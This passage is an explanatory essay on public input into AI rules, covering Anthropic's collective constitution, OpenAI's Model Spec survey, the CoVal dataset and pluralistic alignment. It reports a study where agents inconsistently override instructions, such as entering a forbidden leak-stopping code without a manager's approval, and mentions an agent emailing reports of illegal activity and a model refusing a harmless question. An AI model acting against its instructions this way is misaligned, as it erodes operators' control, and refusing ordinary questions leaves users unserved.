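4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The shares agreeing and disagreeing with the median statement were 75 percentage points apart. The cut-off in the third step was a score of about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85 per cent support in each of the two opinion groups (0.85 × 0.85). If Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas, the public constitution would have included more divisive statements.

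This method finds agreement partly by discarding whatever people disagree about. One opening statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. If each of the two groups had backed a different one, neither statement would have passed. Participants also did not say which principle should win when two conflict, so the model had to resolve such conflicts without their guidance.

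Either opinion group could block a statement by uniting against it, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is not quite fair in objecting that the process is a kind of majority rule. However, a minority spread across both groups could still have lost on every principle.

### How the public's text differed

Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's text emphasises objectivity and presenting all sides more than Anthropic's does, and it includes a preference for answers that suit people with disabilities. More than half its principles encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's text focuses on preventing bad behaviour. Anthropic drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public wrote most of its principles itself, including one to choose the response with "the least jealousy towards humans".

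Some of the overlap came from the researchers, who based seven of the 21 opening statements on Anthropic's constitution. At least three of those seven ended up in the public's version. They cover aggression, threats to humanity, and torture, slavery and cruelty. Huang and colleagues think the opening statements made little difference because participants added so many others. That may be true of the votes, but statements based on Anthropic's constitution are not independent evidence that the public and the company think alike.

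The moderators' judgments about relevance also limited what the public could vote on. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. The question has since become a practical one, because an AI agent with access to email can report illegal activity.

### One model, two constitutions

To see what difference the text made, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, using the same data, settings and human judgments about helpfulness for both. In this kind of training, a model first rewrites its own answers to better follow the constitution's principles. It then compares pairs of answers, using one principle each time to pick the better one. These choices replace human raters' judgments about harm.

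| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's principles evidently did not make the model less capable. The bias test asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, and records whether the model falls back on stereotypes. Bias fell in all nine categories, and the drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle on that subject. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, and two training runs can differ by chance. Because all nine scores come from the same pair of models, their agreement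 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Raters also compared the models for harm. The gap was small, at 22 Elo points, which means raters chose one model about 53 per cent of the time. The paper labels this scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

The models differed more visibly in their answers to particular questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. Huang and colleagues chose questions they expected to divide the models, so these examples show that the constitutions could change a model's answers, but not how often they did.

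The researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. It also cited earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to make an assistant fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. If so, many of the public's broader principles, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", may have had little more effect than a single sentence would.

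Anthropic used very little of the public's text in its products. The model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, mentions one added principle from the project, on disability rights. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), other researchers tried to improve on the method by having the public set the aims and experts write rules meant to achieve them. This makes sense where the public knows what it wants but not how to get it, although experts can change an aim considerably when turning it into rules.

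### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, and credits them with some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a second exercise in much more detail.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, but could explain their opinions in their own language. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Spec. Each person looked at 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different things from a chatbot. Every request came with four possible answers, written by language models to reflect different opinions about how to respond. Participants ranked the answers and gave their reasons.

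OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences in earlier training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings might have matched people's even without the Spec. OpenAI could have tested how much the Spec contributed by having the model rank the answers again without it. An instruction as general as "be objective" also leaves so much to the model's judgment that a good score may reflect that judgment more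 than the company's rules.

OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the changes that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but one researcher can't read the reasons of a million people.

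### Adopted, deferred and refused

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, provided it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording defines general content as content for a broad or unspecified audience, and the rule applies whichever politician, party or campaign the content is about.

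Many participants wanted to go further and let the model tailor political content to particular audiences. OpenAI refused, citing the danger of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this in principle but deferred it pending more work on safeguards. Of these three proposals, OpenAI adopted only the one that clarified its existing policy.

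The refusal is easier to defend than it looks, because participants judged each answer on its own and the survey didn't cover mass production. One leaflet written to suit one voter seems harmless, but ten million leaflets, each playing on a different reader's fears, do harm. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) likewise points out that people may not fully weigh safety in a brief ranking exercise, and it also notes that the provider keeps the final authority.

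Erotica raises the same difficulty because, as OpenAI notes, participants did not have to weigh it against children's safety or users' emotional dependence. Since the company designs the consultation, it can give itself a good reason to overrule the result by leaving out an option's drawbacks.

OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, which is the most serious limit of the exercise. Someone who ranked a blunt answer above an evasive one may have wanted frankness in general, or may only have disliked that evasive answer. OpenAI inferred a rule from many such choices and admits that its interpretation may not match what people meant. It also says that so much automation may weaken the legitimacy the exercise was supposed to provide, because people find the automated steps harder to understand. The company focused on preferences most participants shared and left their disagreements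 for later research.

### Reasons as well as rankings

Some of those disagreements are visible in *CoVal*, a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the same study judged criteria for a good answer as well as the answers themselves. For each request, they rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

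In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to warn him about the law and to avoid repeating the stereotype. They also gave positive ratings to both "a clear moral objection" and a neutral tone that did not scold him, which are hard to combine.

The full version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that are compatible with each other. For the manager, these are to warn him of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of having women in charge, and not encourage job advertisements aimed at men. This leaves out the moral objection, so a model trained on the core version could learn to tell him that discrimination is illegal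 and bad for business, but not that it is wrong.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the sample. The full version can give one person almost as much influence as a small group, because other participants never saw the criteria that people wrote themselves. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria that the answer meets. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 therefore counts for 10 (5 × 2), while one that a single person writes and rates at 8 counts for 8.

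The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, using new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one slightly over 60 per cent of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's average ranking better, ordering about 75 per cent of pairs correctly. This gap is expected if people disagree, because an average is easier to predict than one person's choices. Reporting only the second figure would make the criteria look more widely shared than they are.

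Like a published specification, CoVal's criteria give outsiders something specific to dispute, such as the missing moral objection.

### Three ways to serve many views

Every method described so far produces one set of rules for everyone. Work on pluralistic alignment aims to preserve more of the differences between people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites a distinction that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues drew in 2024 between Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. One of the CoVal requests, about whether universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) would help the US economy, shows how the three differ.

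An Overton-pluralist model sets out the main reasonable positions. Its answer would be that the payments could reduce poverty and support spending, but would be expensive and might discourage work. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate. Participants in CoVal largely wanted this kind of answer. They asked for arguments on both sides and evidence from pilot schemes, and on average rated taking a clear, one-sided stance negatively.

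The main difficulty is deciding which views are reasonable. A model that includes too many will treat a fringe theory as a serious position, while some people will not find their view in the answer if it includes too few. Current models seem to include too few. In a 2025 study, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked about 1,200 Americans whether answers from eight models represented their views. On average, the models covered only 35 to 41 per cent of the distinct viewpoints people held.

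A steerable model answers from whatever point of view the user or operator selects. For example, it could assess basic income as a libertarian or a socialist would. Zhang and colleagues trained models towards traditional or secular values, and their experiments suggest that developers can do this fairly well. However, Sorensen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the usual training of chatbots makes them worse at picking up a new perspective from examples, and proposed a different kind of training that improves this ability.

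Steering can produce a caricature, since a model asked to answer as a libertarian may give the opinions that other people attribute to libertarians. It can also hinder people from changing their values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this risk mathematically. Each simulated assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, based partly on the past, and the user's values drift towards that estimate. Suppose a woman who has always opposed basic income loses her job and begins to reconsider. An assistant that still argues from her opinions of last year would push her back towards opposing it.

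In the simulation, people use an assistant more the better it matches their current values. A user and her assistant can therefore stay closely matched, and she can keep relying on it, while both fail to adjust to changed circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They assumed that a closer match increases use instead of measuring it, so the simulation doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people. But it is a reason to doubt that closely matching a user's values is always good for her.

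A distributionally pluralist model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. If 60 per cent of them thought basic income would help the economy, the model would give that answer in 60 per cent of its replies to the question. The model is useful for simulating surveys but is a poor source of advice, because each user gets one opinion drawn at random, and common prejudices appear as often as they do in the population.

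Models can learn to match public opinion more closely with the right data. In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on thousands of survey questions and reduced the gap between the models' answers and the public's by up to 46 per cent. Nicole Meister and colleagues had earlier found that models are better at describing the spread of opinion than at reproducing it in their own answers, though a description is enough for many purposes.

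A model cannot pursue all three aims in the same answer. Huang and colleagues compared their models' opinions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal, and the model with the public constitution resembled every group less, by 2 to 3 percentage points. They think this is because the public had asked for a model that did not take sides, and the resulting principles on impartiality encouraged it to decline to give an opinion more often.

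### Does the text govern the behaviour?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's products do not always follow the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour. Training can lag behind a new version of the text, and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. No training covers every situation that users create. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reason, and then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI's models have improved over time on a set of test scenarios that the company published based on the Spec, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules.

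Tests of this kind usually check whether a model gives the right response to a given scenario. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* instead examines whether a model's decisions hold together at all. The researchers put nine leading models in charge of three simulated tasks in which several parties wanted different things:

- An agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval.
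- An agent in technical support has instructions to flag customers who need a better plan. An elderly, confused customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company has instructions to link to the privacy policy, while the customer wants a direct answer about it.

The researchers tested whether models chose consistently, without saying which choice was right. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts, and in five versions with rising stakes, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They ran every combination 100 times per model. A consistent agent might intervene or wait, but it should do the same whatever the wording and not switch back and forth as the danger grows. In some further versions, everyone affected agreed and the agent had permission, so one option was plainly better.

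None of the nine models was consistent across all three tasks, and doing well on one did not predict doing well on another. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. Changing the setting that controls a model's randomness could also shift the results by up to 48 points.

The 99-point change is the largest and is not typical. The scenarios were deliberately close calls, where a small influence is most likely to change the outcome, and the agents had to make a single decision under time pressure. The researchers also count an even split between two options as a failure to be decisive. That is reasonable when responding to a chemical leak, but tossing a coin can be a fair way to decide between two equally strong claims.

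Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to control an agent through a written text. OpenAI's Spec has a "chain of command", in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's and the company's hard rules outrank both. An agent that reliably applied such a ranking to the engineer's request would reach the same decision whatever the wording. A business normally gives its agent one set of instructions, so its customers might never notice a problem. But two businesses could give the same instructions in different words and get opposite behavior, and a public that had approved the rule could not know which to expect.

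### Who has the last word?

The companies decide whether public input changes their models. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it revises its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to reuse. The public can comment through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises such as the 2025 survey. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, but the process doesn't oblige it to accept any proposal, however popular.

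The public has the least influence over the rules that users can't change themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt public proposals to change rules higher in this order. Hard rules matter most to people who disagree with them because they can't opt out, whereas a user who dislikes the default tone can ask for another and hardly needs a public consultation.

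OpenAI defends the hard rules by saying that there are few of them and that most prohibit contributing to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. A survey of 1,000 people seems a poor way to decide whether a model may help build a bomb. The company is also legally responsible for its product and knows more than the participants about how people misuse it. These are good arguments for letting the company veto dangerous proposals, but weaker arguments for letting it decide alone which proposals are dangerous. One goal the Spec gives for the whole system is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", and a rule that protects the company may not be the one the public would choose.

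Anthropic has moved further from public drafting. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasoning. The company wrote it with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. This may well have produced a more coherent document than the 95 ideas from the 2023 vote, whose participants had not settled how to weigh the principles against each other. But experts whom a company selects do not represent the public, and explaining the rules better does not give the public a say in them.

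A developer could keep its veto and still give the public more influence by publishing every widely supported proposal, saying whether it accepted each one and why, and asking the original participants whether the final wording was what they meant. OpenAI has released its survey data and explained why it rejected some proposals. Asking participants about the wording would cost little compared with training a model, and it might reveal that the public never intended a rule the company thought it had learned from them.
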